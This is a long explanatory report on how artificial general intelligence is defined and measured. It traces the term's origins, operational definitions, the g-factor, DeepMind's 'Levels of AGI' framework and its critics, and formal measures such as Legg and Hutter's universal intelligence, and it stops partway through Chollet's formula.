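# Measurability and values in definitions of artificial general intelligence

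## AGI, operational definitions and the idea of a deflationary definition

Most people who use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) would agree that it means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a human's and at least as good. They disagree about which abilities count, which humans set the standard, and how anyone could tell that a system had met it. This disagreement matters because AI companies have made AGI their stated goal and some governments refer to it in their policies. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Pei Wang said it was impossible to write a regulation that fits all the definitions.

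Some researchers have responded by looking for a definition that is a neutral convention, is testable, and still covers things people value besides economic output, such as social skill or artistic merit. Critics reply that these demands conflict. Both sides draw on older ideas from physics and the psychology of mental testing about defining something by a test.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud seems to have been the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each set off an unstable arms race, and he used the term for AI that could take over the work of people in factories and armies.

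AI researchers arrived at the same words separately. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (In an interview, the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI*, Goertzel is less certain and credits either Legg or Peter Voss.) The obvious alternative was "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it because it implies that every other system is "weak", which seemed the wrong word for a chess computer as good as Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He liked that "AGI" recalls the "g factor" of general intelligence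 in psychology. But he thought each of the three words was somewhat wrong, noting that no real system is completely general and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is.

The new name also favored one side of a dispute among AI researchers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it appealed to people who thought the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as a pejorative for everyone else's research.

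### Three definitions

Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need one. He added that they need not be conscious.

The best-known definition is in the charter that OpenAI published in April 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

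In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a more abstract definition, covering intelligence in machines or anything else. They took intelligence to measure an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Applying these definitions requires different information. Gubrud's requires comparing a machine with a brain and asking whether it can replace people. OpenAI's requires a list of jobs and some idea of what each is worth, while Legg and Hutter's requires measuring how well a system reaches goals across many settings. The definitions can also disagree about the same systems. For example, a large collection of specialised systems might together cover most of the economy, with each one excellent at one paid occupation and useless outside it. The collection would arguably satisfy OpenAI's definition, which refers to "systems" in the plural, but each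 system would rank low on Legg and Hutter's measure.

OpenAI has not defined AGI consistently. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, an OpenAI page online in 2024, described it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI.

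### Defining a thing by a test

An operational definition states a procedure for deciding whether something falls under a term. The name comes from *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) by the American physicist Percy Bridgman. Bridgman drew on Einstein, who had shown that physicists' notion of simultaneity was inadequate by asking how one would establish that two distant events happen at the same time. Bridgman concluded that a concept means nothing beyond the operations by which we apply it. He accepted the odd consequence that "length" is strictly speaking two concepts, even if the numbers agree wherever both methods work, because we measure a table by laying a rod along it and the distance to a star by optical means.

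Most scientists who talk of "operationalizing" a concept mean something much more modest than Bridgman's thesis. They choose a test for a concept they already have, usually a vague one. The difference matters only when a test goes wrong. Suppose a nursing school examines its students for competence, and one year the answers leak and everyone passes. Someone who treats the exam only as a test of competence can say that it failed to measure competence that year, but someone who believes that competence *is* passing the exam cannot. If the school then writes a better exam, the second person has to say that it tests something else. Problems like this are a large part of why philosophers of science mostly gave up Bridgman's thesis, though scientists continued to choose tests for their concepts.

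The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a theory of this practice, which he called explication: replacing a defective everyday concept with a more precise one that suits some purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies explication to AGI and lists Carnap's standards for the new concept, which are similarity to the old one, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Bridgman's thesis leaves no room for similarity. On Carnap's view, the old concept still constrains the new one, and a precise definition can fail because it no longer addresses what people were asking about.

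Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) is the famous case in AI. Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to settle it by how people ordinarily use the words, since that would reduce it to an opinion poll. He asked instead whether a machine could do well at a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

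Turing seems to have treated success at his game as good evidence that a machine thinks, and failure as much weaker evidence that it doesn't. People often take him for an operationalist of Bridgman's kind, and he did call the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion. But he also granted that there was a strong objection to his test, which was that a machine might do something we ought to call thinking, yet so differently from us that it would lose the game. He replied only that we would not need to worry about this if some machine did play well. If thinking were nothing more than success at the game, the objection would have had no force.

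A definition is operationalizable if someone can turn it into a test on whose result competent evaluators would agree. Aguilera Briones points out that it must be possible to fail such a test. He rates OpenAI's charter definition as middling on operationalizability because it could be measured in principle, but its wording leaves open which occupations count, how good the work must be and how much supervision is allowed.

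### The g factor and its two readings

Psychologists faced the same problem with human intelligence decades before anyone spoke of AGI. When a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial puzzles, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a common factor, which he called *g*, explains this pattern.

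In the simplest version of the model, a person's score on each test is the sum of two parts. One part is the person's level of *g* multiplied by the test's "loading", a number for how strongly the score depends on *g*. The other part is specific to the test. If the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other, and all scores are on a standard scale, then the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 will correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Researchers observe the correlations and use factor analysis to find loadings that would produce them.

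When the loadings fit, *g* can be interpreted causally or as shorthand. On the causal reading, *g* is something real in people, perhaps a property of their brains, that explains why their scores correlate. On the shorthand reading, *g* is a convenient name for that correlation.

The correlations are not enough to decide between these. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise with no general ability. Suppose the mind has many small, independent abilities of equal weight, and each test draws on a random share of them. If the shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, chance overlap between the tests gives expected correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, exactly as before. A good fit therefore does not establish the causal reading, though other evidence may support it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) makes the same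 criticism of factor analysis in general, that it can show a common cause is possible but other causal structures would fit the same data.

They mention the shorthand reading as a way out. If *g* is merely a quick way to communicate how someone did on a group of tests, nobody has to defend it as a cause, but it also no longer explains anything. Saying that a pupil did well at arithmetic and vocabulary "because of her high *g*" would only mean that she did well at things people tend to do well at together. The summary also depends on the particular set of tests, so a different set may give a different *g*.

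### "Intelligence is what the tests test"

In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) attacked the intelligence tests that the US Army had used in the First World War. He warned that because the results come as numbers, people mistake the test for something like a foot rule. He wrote that we have learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers or in bricks, but he did not think we had done the same for whatever the tests measured.

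The psychologist Edwin Boring published his own account, *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the next year, though not as a reply. He wrote that measurable intelligence must at the start mean the capacity to do well in an intelligence test: "Intelligence is what the tests test."

Read as a defence, the maxim is a form of discipline. Boring called it a narrow definition but the only starting point for a rigorous discussion, to be used until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He used it to calm public alarm over army test results that had put the average "mental age" of Americans at about fourteen. Boring answered that this was true only of what the tests test, which stops improving in adolescence, much as height stops increasing a few years later, while skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adult life. The army had competent surgeons who scored low, and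 nobody questioned their value.

The same article is the best evidence for reading the maxim as a warning. Boring wished that psychologists had picked "some other and more technical term", because the ordinary meaning of intelligence is much broader, but he wrote that "the damage is done". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues emphasize this warning. On their reading, the worry is not only that the definition is circular but also that the testers arrived at their concept by setting aside most of what people mean by intelligence and keeping whatever the tests could measure.

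Boring did not keep to his own rule, either. Within a few paragraphs he explained the correlations by a "common factor" and compared intelligence to power in physics, with special abilities as the machines that use it. He was careful about heredity, which he thought nobody had settled, but he had still moved from treating intelligence as a label for test results to the causal reading, in which it drives performance. He seems not to have noticed this step, which the word "intelligence" makes very easy to take.

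### Deflationary definitions of AGI

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply the shorthand reading of *g* to machines. Researchers can agree on a standard for comparing systems consistently without supposing that it is the only real or objective one. A definition of AGI is deflationary if researchers offer it as a convention of this kind, without claiming that it captures what intelligence really is. One of their examples is a 2012 proposal by Adams and colleagues, who wanted a common framework for comparing results and described their requirements as a "convenient point of departure for discussion and collaboration". The other is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", at least in its opening aims.

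Some researchers who borrow from psychology do not adopt this reading. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the results of machine experiments. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise them for assuming that *g* explains human performance and then looking for its counterpart in AI. A definition based on such a factor would not be deflationary, because it would depend on a claim about what produces the scores.

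The parallel with *g* is useful but inexact in one respect. On the shorthand reading, *g* summarises a regularity that psychologists had already found in people. Someone who proposes a convention for AGI has to choose the tests and a way of combining them without knowing that machines show the same regularity. In a related point, Mitchell told Scientific American that an AI system that does well on the bar exam or another test designed for humans will not necessarily be able to do what a person with the same score could do. A convention for AGI therefore has less evidence behind it than *g* had, and depends more on which tests its proposer chooses.

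It also has the same problem with wording as Boring's definition. Few people would object if a committee called some set of results "Index B", but if it called them AGI, people would hear a claim about general intelligence however often the committee denied making one. The field could have had a drier vocabulary from the start. According to Mitchell, some participants in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop wanted to name the subject "complex information processing".

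"Deflationary" has two nearly opposite senses in this literature. Aguilera Briones uses it for the refusal to define AGI, on the view that a single shared definition is not available and perhaps not desirable. His main example is the paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who use the word for the conventions they are criticising, and he classifies "Levels of AGI" differently. Researchers who are deflationary in either sense give up the idea that there is a fact about what AGI really is, but in the 2024 sense they keep a definition and claim less for it, while in Aguilera Briones's sense they do without one. From here on, this report uses the word only in the 2024 sense.

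## Three demands on one definition: the "Levels of AGI" framework and its critics

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues develop their case against deflationary definitions mainly through one example, the "Levels of AGI" framework from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) introduced the framework in *Position* to give researchers and policymakers "a common language to compare models, assess risks, and measure progress". They never call it neutral or deflationary. The critics use those words to describe what a common language seems to offer, and part of the dispute is whether Morris and colleagues promised it.

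### Six principles

Morris and colleagues started from nine earlier definitions and looked for what was worth keeping in each. They liked that OpenAI's definition depends only on what a system does and not on how it works. They set aside "strong AI", in the philosophers' sense of a machine with a mind, because scientists have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious. They ended up with six principles that, in their view, any definition of AGI should satisfy:

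1. Capabilities, not processes. An AGI need not think as humans do, and it need not be conscious.
2. Generality and performance. Breadth is not enough if the system is often wrong. Morris and colleagues used this against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who claimed in 2023 that language models were already AGIs because they could do so many kinds of things.
3. Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones. A robot body makes a system more general but is not a requirement. The ability to learn new skills is, and so is knowing when to ask for help.
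4. Potential, not deployment. A system that could do the work qualifies even if the law keeps it out of use.
5. Ecological validity. The tasks in a test should match real tasks that people value.
6. The path to AGI, not a single endpoint. There should be a series of levels, as there is for driving automation.

The critics' argument depends on the fifth principle. Morris and colleagues interpret value broadly, "not only as economic value but also social value, artistic value, etc." They add that this may mean "eschewing traditional AI metrics that are easy to automate or quantify", because those metrics can miss skills that people would value in an AGI.

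### The grid

The framework is a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems, built for a defined task or set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
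| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

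These are Morris and colleagues' original examples, which they called approximate. The chatbot ratings describe models from 2023.

Levels 2 to 4 compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, which makes the thresholds harder to reach than they look. If one adult in five can read music, a system that sight-reads as well as the median music reader is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults but does better than about 90 per cent of all adults.

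A general system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues do not fix how many tasks count as "most", but they expect a very high percentage, probably below 100. They also do not list the tasks, because they thought that choosing them was too complex and needed people from many organisations and disciplines.

These gaps can decide a system's rating. For example, a system might reach the 50th percentile on 85 of a test's 100 tasks. That would make it a Competent AGI if the pass mark were 80 per cent, but only an Emerging one if it were 90. If the designers then dropped ten of its fifteen failures because they were artistic or social tasks that are hard to score, the system would pass 85 of 90 tasks, or 94 per cent, and meet either pass mark without having improved.

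Aguilera Briones observes that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Morris and colleagues specify which humans, but not which tasks or whether those humans may use AI tools of their own.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, records a separate objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the grid has many grades of performance but only two columns for generality, "narrow" and "general". In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

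Even unfinished, the grid is useful for putting rival definitions on a common scale. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at the Emerging level, Legg's at Competent and OpenAI's at Virtuoso. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may find that they agree about what the systems can do but apply the term to different levels. This is the best argument for a common language, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which level should be called AGI.

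### The charge that the framework is not deflationary

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant that the framework at first looks like a convention. Morris and colleagues ask for shared terms and are willing to change them. They say a future definition might include measures of process if researchers learn to interpret the inner workings of AI systems. People who thought they had captured the real nature of intelligence would presumably be less willing to revise their definition.

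The definition must also use measurable criteria. A shared term is useful for comparing systems only if different people can apply it in the same way, so Morris and colleagues reject criteria that nobody can yet operationalize, such as consciousness. They prefer capabilities to processes partly because capabilities are easier to measure.

But the fifth principle admits tasks that are harder to quantify. The critics point out that this makes the definition harder to operationalize, so the wish for an operationalizable definition cannot be the reason for the principle. They think the principle rests on a value judgment by Morris and colleagues that some things besides economic value are worth aiming for. If the critics are right, the framework depends on that judgment, and someone who rejects the judgment has grounds to reject the framework.

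The critics write that value-laden assumptions are not a flaw and that people can legitimately disagree about them. They object that readers who are told the framework provides a common language will not notice that there is anything to disagree about.

This argument has two weak points. The first is the assumption that a deflationary definition must also be value-neutral. A magazine's editors might rank cities for retired people using a mix of climate, rents and hospitals that they chose and published. The ranking is deflationary because the editors make no claim about what a good city really is, but they are not neutral about what matters in a city. "Levels of AGI" could be a convention of this kind. The fifth principle may show that the framework is not neutral, but it doesn't show that Morris and colleagues claim to have found out what intelligence is.

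The suggestion of inconsistency is also weak, because consciousness and artistic ability are hard to measure in different ways. There is no accepted method for detecting consciousness in a machine, whereas there are plenty of imperfect methods for judging drawings and stories. Morris and colleagues can therefore consistently exclude consciousness and include artistic ability. They still need a reason for including it, though, and the critics are right that the reason is not convenience.

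### One vocabulary for three purposes

The critics also object to Morris and colleagues' aim of using the same terms to compare models, assess risks and measure progress, because the best terms for one purpose may not be the best for another. Choosing terms for assessing risk requires a view about which risks matter most. Someone mainly worried about human extinction might want different standards from someone mainly worried about harms that AI systems already cause.

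Suppose a system is slightly better than an unskilled person at nearly everything and at the 99th percentile of skilled adults in biochemistry. On the grid, it would be an "Emerging AGI". That label fairly summarises its progress towards generality, but it leaves out the skill in biochemistry, which matters most to an official whose job is to prevent biological weapons.

Morris and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They warn that a system with strong knowledge of chemical engineering and weak ethical reasoning could be dangerous, and they recommend that developers publish the levels a model reaches on different tasks. They also add a separate scale of autonomy, from no use of AI to a fully independent AI agent, because risk depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. This is a reasonable way to address risk, but it means a single label is no longer enough. An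 official would need the levels for different tasks, the autonomy level and some opinion about which abilities are dangerous, and could probably ignore the AGI rating.

### The aim that Morris and colleagues did not state

The critics' other evidence is an objection to a rival definition. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial Capable Intelligence", which tests whether an AI system can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 over several months. Morris and colleagues objected that a test aimed only at profit could introduce alignment risks, roughly the danger that a system pursues goals its designers and users would not endorse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues infer that keeping such risks low is at least an implicit requirement of the framework.

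The critics overstate how far Morris and colleagues reject Suleyman's test. Morris and colleagues first complain that the test is narrower than OpenAI's definition, then list alignment risk as an additional drawback. They also praise Suleyman for choosing a complex task that people value, and they later place his definition at the Competent level.

The inference looks sound, however, and the critics could have given more support for it. Morris and colleagues want an AGI benchmark to test whether a system knows when to ask for help and whether it can model its users accurately, and they mention that alignment requires both abilities. Risk assessment, which they named as an aim from the beginning, is a use people are supposed to make of the definition. Choosing the definition's contents so that it is safer to pursue is a different aim. It makes sense only if developers are likely to build towards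 whatever the definition includes, and in that case the definition is also a recommendation about what to build.

### Three demands and two conflicts

The dispute is easier to follow as a disagreement about three demands on one definition: that it be neutral about what is good or worth having, that it be measurable, and that it be open to more than economic values.

Morris and colleagues plainly make the last two demands. The critics attribute the demand for neutrality to them because of the common language, and many readers would do the same. Wider values then conflict with measurability and also with neutrality, but the two conflicts are different, and a good answer to one may do nothing for the other. (Neutrality and measurability look like natural partners, though the critics dispute that too.)

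### Wider values against measurability

This conflict is a matter of degree, because an ability that is "hard to quantify" may still be measurable. A computer can count the spelling mistakes in a letter of condolence but not its failures of tact. But if ten people separately rank the same five letters for tact and produce nearly the same order, they have measured something, though slowly and at some expense. If their rankings differ widely, either tact is not a single quality or these people are not competent judges of it. Nobody can tell which result a given ability will produce without trying it.

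Morris and colleagues can therefore reply that they gave up only ease of measurement. They expected a benchmark to include open-ended and interactive tasks that might need qualitative evaluation. They admitted that these tasks are hard to benchmark but suspected they would have better ecological validity than traditional AI metrics. Because nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, they also wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks.

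I think the reply succeeds against the charge of contradiction, but the price falls on the common language.

Two companies' scores for tact may not be comparable if they use different panels of judges. If testers keep adding tasks, ratings from different years may not be comparable either, and a system could lose its level without changing.

The framework's own examples show how loose such judgements can be. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produced higher-quality pictures than most people can draw. Their own rule requires an Expert system to match the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which is a much higher standard. They offered the rating only as an estimate, but the same mistake would be unlikely in chess, where players have numerical ratings.

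Google DeepMind's later work moves partway back towards measurability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Morris, Dafoe and Legg, divides general intelligence into ten faculties. It proposes scoring a system on each faculty by the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas "Levels of AGI" compared systems only with people who have the skill in question. If one in five adults in the sample could read music, the sight-reading system from the earlier example would rise from the 50th percentile to about the 90th.

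Social cognition is one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues admit that existing tests for it have large gaps, and the company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), launched a hackathon to build the evaluations that the framework needs. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), other researchers already estimate eight capabilities in several AI systems, with margins of uncertainty, and social cognition is among the strongest. These estimates don't guarantee that the test captures what people mean by social ability, but they do show that the ability can be tested at least partly.

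The list omits creativity, although Morris and colleagues named it in 2023 as something a benchmark should cover. Burnell and colleagues explain that people commonly expect creative work to be both novel and of high quality, and that judgements of quality are highly subjective and differ between fields. They keep some components of creativity that they think researchers can test, such as the ability to switch between ways of thinking and to generate many distinct ideas, but a system could do well on all of these and still produce poor creative work. They also leave out alignment with human values because they say it concerns what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

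### Wider values against neutrality

Better tests would not remove the conflict with neutrality. Even if judges agreed completely about the quality of poems, someone would still have to decide whether poems belong in the test, and that decision may involve a judgment about what is good.

Morris and colleagues' best reply is in their discussion of OpenAI's definition, where they object that economic value does not capture everything that may be part of "general intelligence", such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. The critics cite them for the point that the definition assumes other kinds of work to be less valuable, but their objection was about what it leaves out. Pointing out that a definition omits an ability does not imply that the ability is valuable. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues include deception and persuasion among the social skills in their taxonomy while noting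 that either could be harmful, so a high score for deception would not imply approval of it.

If artistic ability belongs in the definition because general intelligence really includes it, then Morris and colleagues are making a claim about what intelligence is, and their definition is no longer deflationary. They could instead argue from usage, as Carnap's standard of similarity would allow, that people who talk about general intelligence already have such abilities in mind, and that a convention that ignored them would define something else. This argument is compatible with a deflationary definition only if the ordinary idea of intelligence is not itself partly a form of praise, and the critics think it is.

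The point about coverage also does not quite fit the fifth principle, where Morris and colleagues choose tasks because people value them, not because they belong to intelligence. Here a defender has to say that Morris and colleagues are reporting values rather than endorsing them. A pollster can find that most people care more about comfort after a death than about help with their taxes, without sharing that preference. Benchmark designers could choose tasks from such a survey, and someone with different tastes could check that they had done it correctly. The wording gives this reading some support, since Morris and colleagues wrote of tasks "that people value", and the critics turned this into a belief that those things are worth aiming for.

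The survey result may well be neutral, but the designers still have to choose whom to ask and how to weigh a few people's passion for poetry against many people's mild interest in football. They also have to say why a test of AGI should follow what people value rather than what people find difficult. Whether these decisions are evaluations depends on how cleanly one can separate description from evaluation. Returning to economic value would not avoid the problem, because somebody would have to choose market prices as the standard.

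### What each response gives up

Researchers who put measurability first give up some of the wider values. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, defines AGI through ten cognitive domains taken from a psychological theory of human abilities. Social or artistic merit counts only as far as it affects the scores in those domains.

Those who want wider values in the definition itself, as Morris and colleagues did in 2023, give up cheap, automatic measurement. Most of them must also give up neutrality, unless they can successfully argue that they are only reporting values. If that argument succeeds, they can meet all three demands to some degree, though with slower tests and less exact comparisons.

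Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give up neutrality because they think no definition of AGI can have it. They are also willing to give up some measurability. They are sympathetic to Attard-Frost's account of intelligence, in which what counts as good performance depends on values and the social setting, though they concede that this account may be harder to operationalize and to use for comparing systems in different settings.

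*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Blili-Hamelin and others, goes further and rejects AGI as the single goal of the field. Someone who accepts this no longer needs one definition to meet all three demands. An economist could use a measure of paid work and an official a list of dangerous abilities, and neither would have to call the result AGI. But they would lose the common scale on which Morris and colleagues hoped to compare systems.

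## The view that AGI should be defined only by what can be measured

One way to resolve the conflict between measurability and wider values is to leave those values out of the definition. On this view, a definition of AGI should include only what people can test, and anything else that matters about an AI system should go by another name.

### The case for putting the test first

If a company announces that its new system is an AGI and a rival denies it, an outsider can settle the dispute with a test, provided both companies accept a definition that comes with one. Without such a definition, they may agree about everything the system can do and still have no way to settle whether it is an AGI. Legg and Veness (2011) argued in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers trying to build it lack reliable ways to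 measure their progress.

If sceptics agreed to a test in advance, it would also be obvious to everyone if they changed their minds after a system passed it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as AI systems master tasks that people once thought required a human mind.

Supporters of this view can accept that tests don't capture all of intelligence. American forecasters rate hurricanes from 1 to 5 by wind speed alone, although water usually kills more people than wind. The rating is still useful because forecasters with the same wind measurements will give a storm the same category, and they can warn about flooding separately. A committee could likewise define AGI by a set of tests and let other people report on a system's tact or taste.

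Measurability can't be the only requirement, though. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered treating AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is measurable, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent. So even people who want a measurable definition rely on an idea of intelligence they had before they chose the test, as Carnap's standard of similarity suggests they would.

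In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) argues for scores in more detail. He compares single tasks that a machine passes or fails, such as making coffee, with scored sets of many tasks, like those psychologists give people. He judges both by twelve criteria, including informativeness, objectivity and practicality, and prefers the scored sets on every one. If two systems both fail to make coffee, the result doesn't show which came closer. Human judges also make a test slow, expensive and hard to repeat.

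His comparison is a little unfair, since one of the tests he counts as pass-or-fail gives a score, the percentage of human jobs a machine can do. His reasoning also shows how a preference for measurement can influence what people measure. He recommends mathematical tasks because they introduce little bias and have exact scoring rules. These are good qualities in a test, but they don't show that mathematics is a large part of general intelligence.

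General intelligence involves many tasks, so anyone defining it by measurement must decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. This is harder than scoring a single task, and the main proposals differ mostly in how these decisions are made.

### Weighting every environment by its simplicity

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they imagine an agent that, in each round, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 from its environment and then chooses an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins money for a correct guess. It seems to them that any game, problem or test fits this pattern, because the designer can express the goal through the rewards.

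Legg and Hutter then had to decide how to count rewards over time. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 every round, while another averages 0.2 over 80 rounds of exploring and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how patient one is. The usual solution is a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less, but somebody has to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition, "not a range of definitions that vary according to a free parameter", so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. As they acknowledge, this puts the preference about time into the environments.

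Their formula for the intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person at a keyboard.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
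- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. If the coin game pays half a point for a correct guess in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on, an agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time and can expect 0.5. An agent that always guesses two heads can expect 0.25.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
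- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and an environment with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1 either.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, and an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong.

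*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to doubt that appeal is that the razor concerns what to believe, and it doesn't follow that simple environments should count for more in a measure of ability, especially if the agent will have to deal with hospitals and governments.

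The formula leaves out nearly all the specific things that people care about. Comforting a grieving friend is an environment in principle, but any program that described it would be enormously long, so the formula would give it almost no weight. Legg and Hutter answer that intelligence is a very general ability that affects many kinds of performance, rather than the ability to do any specific thing. An agent that learned quickly from rewards of any kind would presumably learn about friends as well.

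Nobody can calculate the score either, because it is an infinite sum and no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness call the measure only "asymptotically computable" and say that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter distinguish definitions of intelligence from tests of it, and they offered the formula as a definition, so it is a good example of a definition that is mathematically exact but cannot be operationalized.

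### The choice of reference machine

The formula has a free parameter, the programming language, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. In theory, choosing a language means choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine alters Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever is being described. This does little harm in prediction, because a predictor with a badly chosen machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

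A fixed number of bits can matter much more when the measure ranks agents. Suppose only two environments existed, one that rewards solving puzzles and one that rewards pressing the same button forever. A puzzle-solver earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and a button-presser does the opposite. On a machine where the puzzles take 3 bits to describe and the button takes 10, the puzzle-solver scores 0.125 and the button-presser about 0.001. On a machine where these lengths are swapped, each length differs by only seven bits, but that changes each environment's weight by a factor of 128 and reverses the scores.

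*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that something like this happens with the full measure. Its main example concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter that gets the highest possible score on whichever reference machine it is built for. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. An AIXI built for this machine will follow the rule unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never tries breaking the rule, it never learns that doing so would have been harmless.

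With a different machine, AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum, and any rule that a computer could follow can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to propose, is "entirely subjective".

A defender could reply that these machines are contrived, and that perhaps researchers should use a natural one. Leike and Hutter call one of their own constructions unnatural, because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that a short program be able to simulate the chosen machine on some reference machine, but notes that researchers would then have to choose the reference machine.

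This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the formula captures what intelligence really is, but a smaller one for a deflationary definition. A committee could pick a simple machine, publish it and use it consistently. The definition would then be a convention with a free parameter, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

### Scoring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, started from a different complaint in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or build it into the system. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns what it already knows and the practice it gets into skill at new tasks. With some of the indices removed, his formula is

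$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

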